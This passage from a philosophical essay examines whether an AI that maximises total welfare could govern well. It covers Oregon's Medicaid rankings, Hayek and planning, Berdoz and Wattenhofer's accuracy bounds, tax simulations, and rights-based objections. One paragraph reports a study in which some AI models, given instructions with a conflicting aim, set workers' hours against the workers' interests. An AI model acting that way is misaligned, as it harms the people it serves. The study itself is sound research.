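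The commission removed the survey results and made another list, relying more on its members' judgement. About 85% of the items kept almost the same rank. Bill Clinton's administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994.

In its first three years the plan insured more than 100,000 extra people, and complaints about the list became rare. Most of the treatments below the line did little good, and doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis that was above it. Also, 87% of patients belonged to health plans that could choose to pay for excluded treatments. One of these plans approved a $75,000 treatment, including a bone marrow transplant, for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line.

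Bad data may explain why the 1990 list failed. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's rankings with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. They found practically no correlation for the 1990 list (−0.08). For the lists that the commissioners made after dropping the formula, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.39. Perhaps the public never saw a real ranking by cost-effectiveness, and would have found one less strange than the 1990 list.

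DiPrete and Coffman think the principle was at fault because the formula could measure what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. A utilitarian would reply that the importance of treating a condition is the benefit of treating it, which the formula already includes. But better data would not remove every ordering that people dislike. In the example of the tooth and the operation, the figures are correct and the tooth still comes first. HM Treasury seems to recognise a limit of this sort, since it does not intend its values for life and health to be used in emergencies or rescues.

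Both explanations are probably partly right. The data were clearly poor, but the commissioners did not rerun the formula with better data, so we do not know how much of the result they would have accepted. They put life-saving treatments in a separate category at the top, so that no number of capped teeth could outrank a life-saving treatment.

### Happiness as a condition of subsidy

This year, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed using predictions of happiness to decide which AI companies deserve public support. They argue that the European public subsidises the industry through tax breaks, access to land and electricity, and looser regulation, and gets little in return. Under their proposal, a company would have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness before policymakers granted or extended its subsidy, and policymakers would then hold it to that prediction.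 They focus on three sources of happiness: bonds with other people and with nature, the ability to do things well, and the sense that one's actions are one's own.

Such predictions could be very hard to check. Suppose a company promises that its product will raise life satisfaction by 0.01 points among a million users. At the UK Treasury's rate, that would be worth £130 million a year. But if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need more than 600,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators could look for larger effects on, say, friendship, but then they would need to know how much happiness friendship brings. The company would also have a reason to raise the scores by any means available.

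### Calculation under review

In the American and British cases, people outside the calculation could change or reject it. Oregon's commissioners discarded a list, a new American administration withdrew the income weights, and British ministers raised a threshold that NICE could not raise without their direction. HM Treasury tells officials that the ratio of benefits to costs is not enough to show whether a project is good value, but its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-makers were still giving these ratios too much emphasis. If nobody feels able to go against a number that officials offer as advice, it can determine the decision.

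Political review did not always improve the result. Oregon's commissioners removed orderings that hardly anyone would defend, but the York figures suggest that patients will lose more health than they gain from the new NICE threshold. A supporter of a Bentham machine could fairly point to this, and add that money, healthy years and satisfaction are all partial measures, and that a machine that measured welfare itself might not produce rankings like Oregon's.

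These cases cannot settle the question, because none of these governments measured total welfare or let a formula make the final decision. When Oregon's formula ranked dental treatment above treatment for serious illnesses, the commissioners saw the list before any patient lost treatment because of it. An AI in charge of Medicaid would have funded treatments in that order unless it could have found out for itself that the ranking was wrong.

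## Could a machine find the best policy?

Suppose the machine already knows, on a common scale, how much welfare each person would have in any state of society. It still has to find out which policy leads to the best of those states. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a central planner could run a socialist economy, which is a closely related problem.

### Prices, equations and local knowledge

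In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners who own all the means of production cannot tell which way of producing something costs least. People in his socialist state still trade consumer goods such as beer and cigars, so those goods have prices, but mines and machines have none because the state never sells them. Suppose the planners have to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Each project ties up a different mix of steel, cement and skilled labour for years. A private firm would add up the cost of each mix in money. The planners know that more electricity is better than less, but without prices for these resources they cannot tell which project would leave more for houses and hospitals.

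A machine that knew everyone's utilities could work back from what people gain from houses and electricity to what a tonne of steel is worth. It could also count the beauty of a waterfall that the dam would spoil, which Mises conceded money prices leave out. But the value of steel depends on everything people could make from it, so the machine would have to work out values for the whole economy at once.

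Economists had already written that problem as a set of equations, one for each good. Hayek and Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find the solution by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Nearly thirty years later, he thought trial and error was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, though he admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

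By then Friedrich Hayek had made a different objection, which faster computers do not obviously meet. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no single mind ever has all the numbers in the equations. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge is spread over millions of people. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates Hayek's point that it often changes too fast for anyone to centralise it while it is still useful. Statistics lose it because they have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

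Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and canneries on other continents use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek later added that competition leads people to discover things. A manager looks for and finds a cheaper way to fire roof tiles because his firm will lose customers if he doesn't, and he couldn't have reported the method to a planner before he found it.

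The American political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described what happens when a government acts on a simplified picture. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they cleared the mixed woodland and planted rows of spruce, which were easy to count. The first crop did very well, but the second did much worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil healthy. Nobody had recorded these, since they were not timber. Scott thought states make the same mistake with farms and cities when they overrule people whose practical skills are hard to put into words.

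A computer can store a far more detailed description of a forest than those foresters could, but someone still has to realise that the description should include dead wood. Knowing everyone's utilities would not help with this, because the foresters knew what they wanted but were wrong about what produced it.

### How long would the sum take?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the American statistician Cosma Shalizi, takes up Lange's claim about speed. Shalizi assumes that the planners have a goal and complete data, and asks how long a computer would need to find the best plan. He considers linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for finding the most valuable mix of products when each one uses up inputs in fixed proportions. For a plan with n quantities to decide, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to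 n³·⁵.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A plan has to count the same product in different places as different quantities, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations, that makes 12 billion quantities. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could handle 12 million quantities in one second. A problem a thousand times larger takes 1,000³·⁵ (about 30 billion) times as long, so a single plan would take roughly a thousand years.

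That estimate is out of date. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method in which the number of steps grows roughly like n²·³⁷. On Shalizi's other assumptions, the calculation would take about five months instead of a thousand years. The method is a theoretical result with overheads that could be very large in practice, but it shows how much the obstacle depended on the mathematics known in 2012.

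Some of Shalizi's other points have lasted better. Settling for a nearly optimal plan saves hardly any computing time. Splitting the economy into parts and planning each separately saves a great deal, but then the parts interfere with each other, much as firms do in a market. The assumption that inputs rise in fixed proportion to output is also unrealistic. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries five passengers or two hundred. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Factory managers also lie to planners about what they can produce, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical remedy for this.

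Shalizi still thought planning could work in limited areas, and that these would grow with computing power. A Bentham machine might only need to plan in such areas. It could choose only tax rates and hospital sites, and leave coats to the market if it calculated that this would produce more welfare. It would then have to predict how people would respond to its choices, and the accuracy of those predictions would matter more than the arithmetic.

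### Does AI change Hayek's answer?

Hayek wrote that local knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics. A 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, concluded from this that not even an all-powerful language model could handle such knowledge. The American economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) doubt this. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they point out that Hayek's examples are out of date. Software can track half-empty lorries and surplus stock, and a retailer's head office can learn from its tills what a shopkeeper once knew about his customers. AI systems can also learn skills from recordings of experts at work, even when the experts cannot explain what they do.

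Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. As long as only the manager knows what her neighbourhood likes, she should own her café, because she will put more effort into learning if she keeps more of the reward. Once AI can copy her knowledge to head office, this reason for local ownership disappears, and the gains from running the cafés together may justify central ownership. Suppose a manager working alone could realise half the value of her extra effort. Central ownership is then certain to do better in the model if running the cafés together makes that effort more than 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as valuable.

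In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that the knowledge could just as well flow the other way. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, and AI could give that knowledge to someone who runs a single café. He also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms, and he seems right to. A café chain has one clear aim, profit, and can see from its rivals' results whether it is doing badly, whereas a world government would have no rivals to compare itself with.

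Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples answer Hayek's argument about moving knowledge from one place to another. They do less to answer his argument about discovering it, and accurate AI could make discovery harder. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people whose own efforts to learn add to a common stock of general knowledge. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, and people readily cut back their effort in response, the stock eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice. In this model, welfare is highest at some intermediate level of accuracy. The collapse is a theoretical possibility, not an observed effect, but it would be a problem for a machine that depends on people to find things out.

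Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a simulated planner with a simulated market in invented economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner did better in all fifteen of the main test economies. In the first ten, its average score for lost welfare, which combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But he warns that his design favours the planner. The planner uses information about which industries supply which, and the firms do not. In a typical economy, about 41% of industries had no firm. The program also set the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance. He acknowledges that his result is almost no evidence about real planning. His economies also contained none of the kind of knowledge that Hayek had in mind.

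### Society as a decision process

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, the Zurich computer scientists Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) try to state exactly how good a machine's knowledge would have to be. They describe government as a repeated choice. At each step, society is in some state s, which covers everything about its members and their surroundings. The machine picks an action a from a finite list, and society moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and the action.

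The machine's reward for that step is a social welfare function of everyone's utilities in the new state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow a whole family of these functions. One member is the average, which ranks states in the same order as the utilitarian sum when the population is fixed. Others give more weight to the worse off. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ each time, so the machine's aim is to make

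W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

as high as it can expect to, where W₁ is welfare after the first step, W₂ after the second, and so on.

The machine does not know the true probabilities p. It has a world model, p̂, and consults the public in this way:

1. For each action, it draws many possible futures from the world model.
2. It describes each future to a random sample of citizens, who rate how satisfied they would be.
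3. It combines the ratings into a welfare score and averages the scores over the futures.
4. It repeats the exercise from the imagined futures, several steps ahead, and chooses the action with the best expected total.

Sampling works well for an average but badly for maximin. If one person in a county of 100,000 is worse off than everyone else, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing her.

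Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computer could in principle find a policy within ε of the best possible total if the world model is accurate enough. They measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = p(s₁) × ln(p(s₁)/p̂(s₁)) + p(s₂) × ln(p(s₂)/p̂(s₂)) + …

which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and grows as they move away from the truth. For every state of society and every action, D has to be less than

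ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals.

Suppose utilities run from about 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95. The highest possible total is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, so ΔW is 20. If we are content to come within 1 of the best total, the bound is

1² × 0.05⁴ / (8 × 20²) = 0.00000625 / 3,200

or about 2 in a billion. A result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into ordinary probabilities. The model's probability for any event can differ from the true one by at most √(D/2), which here is about 3 in 100,000.

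No model of society comes close to meeting this bound. In the county hospital example, a model that put the chance of the bridge at 26% instead of 25% would have a divergence of 0.00026, more than 130,000 times the bound. We also couldn't check whether a model met the bound. We would need to watch about 200 million similar bridges for the observed frequency to typically be within 3 in 100,000 of the truth. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that we could measure the model's accuracy exactly only if we already knew the true probabilities.

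The bound is so tight mainly because the machine plans many steps ahead, and small errors at each step add up. If each step counted half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5), the machine's probabilities could be off by about 3 in 1,000 for the same proportional shortfall.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much worse model may still lead to a near-optimal policy. The county's best site changes only when the chance of the bridge passes one in two, so a forecast of 1% or 49% would produce the same decision as a perfect one. The theorem shows how much we would have to know to prove in advance, by this method, that a machine would govern almost perfectly. It does not show that a machine with an ordinary world model would govern badly.

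Berdoz and Wattenhofer's procedure also requires too much computation to be feasible. With the same figures, a perfect world model and only two possible actions, their formulas require the machine to look at least 158 steps ahead and sample more than 30 billion futures to score each action. In a county of 100,000, the random sample of citizens would have to include everyone. These numbers come from a proof that guards against the worst case, so a practical system could surely manage with fewer steps and samples, though without the guarantee.

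The two authors doubt that such a policy could be a primary tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They suggest using the same method for the more modest purpose of stopping another system from taking destructive actions.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that people can take in a description of a whole society and that their preferences never change. A valley resident who has never lived near a doctor might rate a future with a hospital at 0.5 today and at 0.9 after using it for a year. They accept that the assumption of fixed preferences is open to challenge, but say it is unclear how to model changing ones.

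### Citizens who know the rule

The procedure also takes people's ratings at face value, although they have a reason to misstate them. Suppose three residents rate a bus, a pool and a library from 0 to 10, and the machine adds up the ratings. Their honest answers would be:

| | Bus | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Clara | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 14 |

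The pool should win. But Alice wants the bus, and if she claims that the pool is worth 0 to her, its total falls to 13 and the bus wins with 15. If Ben expects this, he can't make the pool win, but he can raise his rating of the library to 10 so that it wins with 20. The library has the lowest true total of the three, and Alice likes it least.

A cleverer way of counting would not remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one option from people's rankings. If at least three options can win and no one person's ranking always decides the result, then in some situations someone can do better by giving a false ranking. Gibbard's proof also covers rules that ask for ratings, as long as they don't use chance.

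One way round the theorem is to charge people for their influence. In a Groves mechanism, each person pays the amount by which their answer makes everyone else worse off. Suppose each point is worth £1. Without Alice, the library would win, and Ben and Clara would get 14 points between them. If she answers honestly, the pool wins and they get 13, so she pays £1 and has a net gain of £6. Lying to get the bus would leave her worse off, because the others would get only 5 points and she would pay £9, reducing her net gain to £1.

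This works if £1 is worth the same to a given person whatever happens. But £1 may still be worth more to Alice than to Ben, so the totals still favour people who have more to spend. Fernández Salguero tested lying in his simulation and found that it did not benefit the liar, but he points out that he had penalised only one kind of exaggeration, which is a much weaker safeguard than a Groves mechanism.

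We assumed that the machine knows everyone's utilities, so perhaps it would not have to ask people about them. It would still need facts that people have reasons to hide, such as what it would cost a firm to cut its pollution. Even if nobody could hide anything, people would change their behaviour once they knew how the machine decides.

Suppose 100 households are thinking of moving to a plain beside a river. Each would gain 2 units of welfare from the view but lose 10 in a flood that is certain to come. A flood barrier would cost 900 units. The households know that once they have built their houses, a machine that maximises welfare will build the barrier, because it would prevent a loss of 1,000. So they move, and society is 900 − 200 = 700 units worse off than if they had stayed where they were.

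The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a flood plain to make this point in 1977. A year earlier, Robert Lucas had argued more generally that a model based on how people behaved under an old policy may fail under a new one, because they will adjust to it. A Bentham machine could try to prevent the move by promising never to build the barrier, but the households would have to believe that a machine devoted to their welfare would let 100 homes flood when it could save them at a profit.

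The example also falls outside Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, in which the next state of society depends only on the present state and the machine's latest action, but the households decide whether to move based on what they expect the machine to do later. In 1948 Dubarle feared that forecasts of human affairs would be unstable for much the same reason.

### Taxes for simulated people

A machine can allow for such reactions by letting simulated people respond to a policy while it is still designing it. Researchers at the software company Salesforce did this between 2020 and 2022 with a system called the AI Economist. A small group of simulated workers with different levels of skill gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A simulated planner set their income taxes, and the planner and workers all learned by trial and error. The planner's score was total output multiplied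 by a measure of equality. Its taxes scored at least 16% higher than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

The workers found a way to avoid some of the tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the planner's rates still did well. This is an advance on a model in which people never react. But these workers couldn't emigrate, hire accountants or vote the government out, as real taxpayers can.

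In two 2025 simulations, language models played the people. The LLM Economist simulated up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds modelled on American census data, and used a language model to propose changes to their tax brackets. TaxAgent similarly combined simulated households with a tax-setting model. Both teams reported better results than the Saez formula gave. A language model has probably been trained on more writing about how people react to taxes than any economist has read, so its guesses may be useful. But it doesn't live with the effects of a tax, and a planner trained on these simulated workers learns how language models behave when asked to play workers, which may differ from how real workers behave.

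If real people let AI systems make decisions for them, tax records may also stop revealing how a tax affects welfare, as Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) show in *Welfare-Opaque Income*. Suppose two drivers earn the same, but one chose her own hours while the other's were chosen by an app that pushes him to work longer than he would like. A small tax rise makes each drive an hour less. Apart from the tax she pays, she is hardly affected, because the last hour was barely worth working, but he benefits from working less. The tax office can't see this difference because the figures for both drivers are identical.

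Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 tests of how five AI models would choose a worker's hours. When the models had only the worker's interests to serve, they picked the best option in essentially every run. When their instructions contained a conflicting aim, GPT-mini mostly chose more work than was best for the worker, GLM mostly chose less, and Claude largely kept to the best option. A government would need to know which model each worker used and what instructions that model had.

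AI can also search for rules of conduct. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents on a grid of 36 squares to collect materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least. Another AI repeatedly rewrote the agents' rules and kept the versions that scored best on a combined measure of output, survival and peace. Its rules scored 0.556 out of 1, compared with 0.332 for a set that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and 0.249 for rules based on being helpful, harmless and honest.

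The winning rules told agents to hand in materials at once, and the agents almost stopped communicating. Most of the gain came from the resulting rise in output. Survival was the same under all three sets of rules, because the game always eliminated four of the six agents. So the search found rules that worked well in this game, but it could not assess whether the game should eliminate anyone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple world limits how far their results apply to real ones.

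### Forecasting real events

Real events are a harder test, because nobody can design them to suit the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI models and people forecast future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, and adjusts it for how hard the questions are. Lower scores are better. If you give an event a 70% chance and it happens, you score 0.3² = 0.09. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

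In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in the comparison. GPT-4, two years older, had scored 0.131. If the trend continued, the institute expected models to catch up with the superforecasters in late 2026, though it gave a range of about two years. Newer models may already have caught up. Few government officials are superforecasters, so machines probably predict many events better than the people who make policy.

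Predicting the effects of a policy is different from predicting next month's inflation, which anyone can check next month. The county needs a forecast for each of the two hospital sites, but only one can ever be checked. If it builds in the valley, nobody will find out how the town would have fared with a new hospital. A machine could therefore predict the valley's results exactly and still have chosen the wrong site.

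Governments have the same difficulty, and sometimes they can overcome it with an experiment. A health service can send appointment reminders to a random half of its patients and see whether they turn up more often than the rest. A machine could run thousands of such trials and learn from all of them, so for such decisions the weaker version of the third premise, that it would come closer to the best policy than human governments do, is very plausible. It is much less clear for a new constitution or a world tax, where there is no comparison group and the results may take decades to appear. A machine with an excellent record on hospital reminders might also make these decisions better than a parliament, but its record would be weak evidence of that.

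## The objection that a sum permits the sacrifice of individuals

Suppose the machine can measure welfare, add it up and find the policy with the highest expected total. The fourth premise says that nothing else matters in choosing between policies. Critics reject it because a total can rise while some people's lives get much worse. Rawls gave the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

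1. A prudent person accepts a loss now for a greater gain later, as when she goes to the dentist, because she will get the gain herself.
2. Utilitarianism tells a society to weigh gains against losses in the same way, even when they fall on different people.
3. The right principle for regulating anything depends on what kind of thing it is.
4. A society is made up of separate persons. If Martin suffers so that Ruth can gain more, her gain does not make good his loss.
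5. So the principle that suits one person's choices about her own life is the wrong one for a society.

Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* (2020) notes that he was appealing to a supposed fact about what persons are. Sen and Williams similarly complain that, under utilitarianism, persons count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national fuel consumption.

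The fifth step does not follow from the other four. They show that comparing society to one prudent person is not enough to justify adding up people's welfare, but many arguments for utilitarianism make no such comparison, as Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, starts from conditions on rankings of prospects, although requiring society's ranking to be as consistent as one person's comes close to the comparison.

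Critics therefore need a direct reason to treat trade-offs between people differently from trade-offs within one life. Nozick's reason was that a person used for another's benefit has only one life and gets nothing in return for the sacrifice. Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses, and Rawls's own theory requires them of the rich. This seems a good answer to the claim that every loss needs compensation, but it does not show that there is no limit to what a society may take from one person.

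Critics also object that utilitarianism treats people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. They answer that a utilitarian can value each person separately and should feel torn. They may be right about how Connie should feel, but that would not change what a machine did, because the totals are the same whether or not anyone regrets the loss.

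### A majority that enjoys a ban

Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 100,000 belong to a religion that the others dislike. Banning its worship would lower each member's welfare by 50 units and raise everyone else's by 1 unit. The losses come to 5 million and the gains to 9.9 million, so an AI that maximises total welfare would impose the ban. It would do so whenever the majority's average gain was above 0.51 units. A smaller minority would have even less protection, because its total losses would be smaller and more people would gain. If the religion had only 10,000 members, an average gain of just over 0.05 units would be enough.

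A vote would protect them even less. If each person in the majority gained only 0.3 units, they would still vote for the ban, but the machine would reject it.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, considered a Nazi who wants to be rid of Jews. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi wanted this strongly enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause. But the ban wins even though nobody in the majority cares very much about it, because they outnumber the religion's members 99 to 1.

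Hare's remarks about sadists are more useful here. He argued that we can often give sadists other pleasures, and that letting them have their way would do enormous harm to everyone else. If the ban made a million members of other minorities afraid of being next, and each lost 5 units as a result, the total losses would rise to 10 million and the machine would reject the ban. Real persecution usually has effects like this, so the machine would probably reject most of it. But the worshippers' safety would then depend on how frightened other people were, which seems the wrong reason for leaving them alone.

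### Agony for one person, a small pleasure for millions

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon devised a case in which nobody is malicious. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a very large number of people are enjoying. Suppose the hour of pain reduces Jones's welfare by 5,000 units and the interruption would reduce each viewer's by 0.01. A station that maximised total welfare would leave him there once the audience passed 500,000. Most people think the size of the audience is irrelevant. Oregon's commissioners took a similar view when they moved life-saving treatments above any number of capped teeth.

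Chappell and Meissner suspect that this judgement comes from our inability to grasp large numbers. People respond in much the same way to a million small losses as to a billion, although a billion is a thousand times worse. They also use an argument by the British philosopher Derek Parfit against the view that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. Everyone gains one year if the community always chooses the year, but about two years if it always chooses the minutes, since a year has 525,600 minutes. Chappell and Meissner add that an extra minute for everyone is worth the same however often it has been given before, so the minutes must also be better in a single choice.

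Critics can accept the arithmetic and still treat a single choice differently from one repeated for everyone. When the choice is repeated for everyone, each person comes out ahead, so nobody is sacrificed. In the single choice, one person loses a year and nobody else gains more than a minute.

This helps distinguish Jones's case from the ban. Before the accident, anyone might have been in Jones's place. A football fan might well accept a tiny risk of an hour's agony in return for a lifetime of uninterrupted matches, just as fans accept a small risk of death when they drive to the stadium. The religious minority has no similar reason to accept the ban, because its members know in advance that they will lose and others will gain.

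### The utility monster

Utilitarians often claim that maximising total welfare favours equality anyway. Hare argued that it does because an extra pound does less good the more pounds someone has, and because inequality breeds envy and hatred. He thought utilitarians need not fear that their theory would support extreme inequality in a modern society. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up, so maximising total welfare would require us to sacrifice ourselves to it.

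The problem arises even with a much milder utility monster. Suppose two people share 100 units of resources. The first gets √x units of welfare from x units of resources, and the second gets 3√y from y. For both, each extra unit of resources does less good than the last.

| First person's share | Second person's share | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
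| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

As in Edgeworth's coal example, the total is highest when a little more would do equal good to either person, which is when

1/(2√x) = 3/(2√y)

and so y = 9x. The first person keeps 10 units because her first few do her a lot of good. If the second person's multiplier were 10 instead of 3, she would keep only 1.

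If both people got √x welfare from a share of x, the equal split would be best, with a total of 14.1 against 12.6 for shares of 10 and 90. The falling value of extra resources therefore favours an equal split only when people turn resources into welfare at the same rate. Edgeworth used the same reasoning to defend the privileges of his class. The reasoning is more troubling when the first person cannot enjoy much because she is ill. An equal share already leaves her with a third of the other person's welfare, and maximising the sum then takes away four-fifths of that share.

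Parfit doubted that we can imagine a being whose life goes a million times better than ours, so he thought our reactions to Nozick's utility monster were unreliable. This is fair, and it matters for digital beings, which might have a vast capacity for welfare. But we can easily imagine a person who gets three times as much welfare from the same amount of money as someone else does.

### Extra weight for the worse off

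Parfit also proposed prioritarianism, which keeps the sum but avoids some of these results. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. One version takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding. The best division of the 100 units is then about 32 and 68, instead of 10 and 90, and total welfare falls only from 31.6 to 30.4.

This is less drastic than maximin, which considers only the worst-off person. Chappell and Meissner note that maximin requires giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than preventing a nuclear war that would start after that person's death. Maximin also has its own version of the utility monster, a person so ill that she stays worst off whatever we spend on her. If each pound helps her very slightly, maximin requires us to spend almost everything on her.

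Giving extra weight to the worse off does less for the religious minority. Suppose everyone starts with a welfare of 60, and the ban lowers each member of the minority to 10 and raises everyone else to 61. If the machine adds up the square roots of welfare, the gains are 636,000 and the losses 458,000, so it still imposes the ban. Logarithms favour the worse off more strongly, and with them the gains are 164,000 and the losses 179,000, so the machine rejects the ban. But if the majority grew from 9.9 million to 11 million, the gains would rise to 182,000 and the machine would impose it. However steep the weighting, a large enough majority can outweigh the minority as long as each small gain still counts for something.

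*Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) argues that prioritarianism also fails to take the distinction between persons seriously, in much the same ways as utilitarianism. Parfit thought it was often right to add up small benefits. He thought it would be better, for example, to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than fifty more years to one adult. A designer could easily give extra weight to the worse off, since this changes only the formula. But the machine would then no longer maximise total welfare, so anyone who makes this change gives up the fourth premise as it stands.

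### Preferences about other people

Another response is not to count the majority's pleasure in the ban. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he thought that counting external preferences is double counting.

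Suppose a council must choose between a pool and a library, and utility now means the strength of people's preferences. Forty swimmers want the pool and fifty readers want the library, each with a strength of 10, so the library wins by 500 to 400. But twenty other people, who neither swim nor read, admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool, each with a strength of 6. This adds 120 to the pool's total, so it wins by 520 to 500. The readers lose because other people think more highly of swimmers, which seems to break Bentham's rule that each person should count for one.

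If we ignore external preferences, the case for the ban disappears, because no gain is left to offset the minority's loss of 5 million units. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

The preferences to exclude are hard to separate from the rest. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, considers people who object to sexual posters in their street. They may dislike the sight, be ashamed of their own interest in it, or despise the neighbours who enjoy it. Dworkin thinks these motives are so mixed that more information would not help, because our words for motives are not precise enough to separate them. If he is right, a machine that could read everyone's thoughts would have the same difficulty. He proposes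 instead that the law should not seriously harm anyone when the only justification is a preference that may be mixed with contempt for people like them.

Excluding external preferences would also remove kind ones, such as a mother's wish for her adult son to be happy, or a neighbour's wish for the worshippers to be left in peace. Excluding only the unkind ones requires a moral judgement about which ones are unkind. Sen and Williams point out that Harsanyi's own objection to envy is a negative attitude to other people's preferences, so a purely formal rule might exclude it too. And if welfare is pleasure, a machine that ignores the majority's enjoyment of the ban no longer measures total welfare.

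Dworkin called rights "trumps". If someone has a right to worship, officials must not stop her even if they correctly believe that the community would be better off without her religion. Dworkin's objection applies even when the calculation is correct, so a more accurate machine would not remove it.

### A right to one private choice

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a very small right of this kind can conflict with what everyone wants. His example concerns two people, Lewd and Prude, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read the book, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

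Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude would rather nobody read it, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so that must rank higher too. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains, the ranking is then circular, and whatever a planner chooses, another option ranks above it.

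Sen's general result is that no rule can do all of the following, whatever preferences people have:

- give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each;
- rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it;
- avoid circles, so that there is always a best option.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of slides on the theorem, shows that it holds with even weaker rights. Prude could have a right to refuse the book but no right to insist on reading it. Redefining freedom may not help either, since *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

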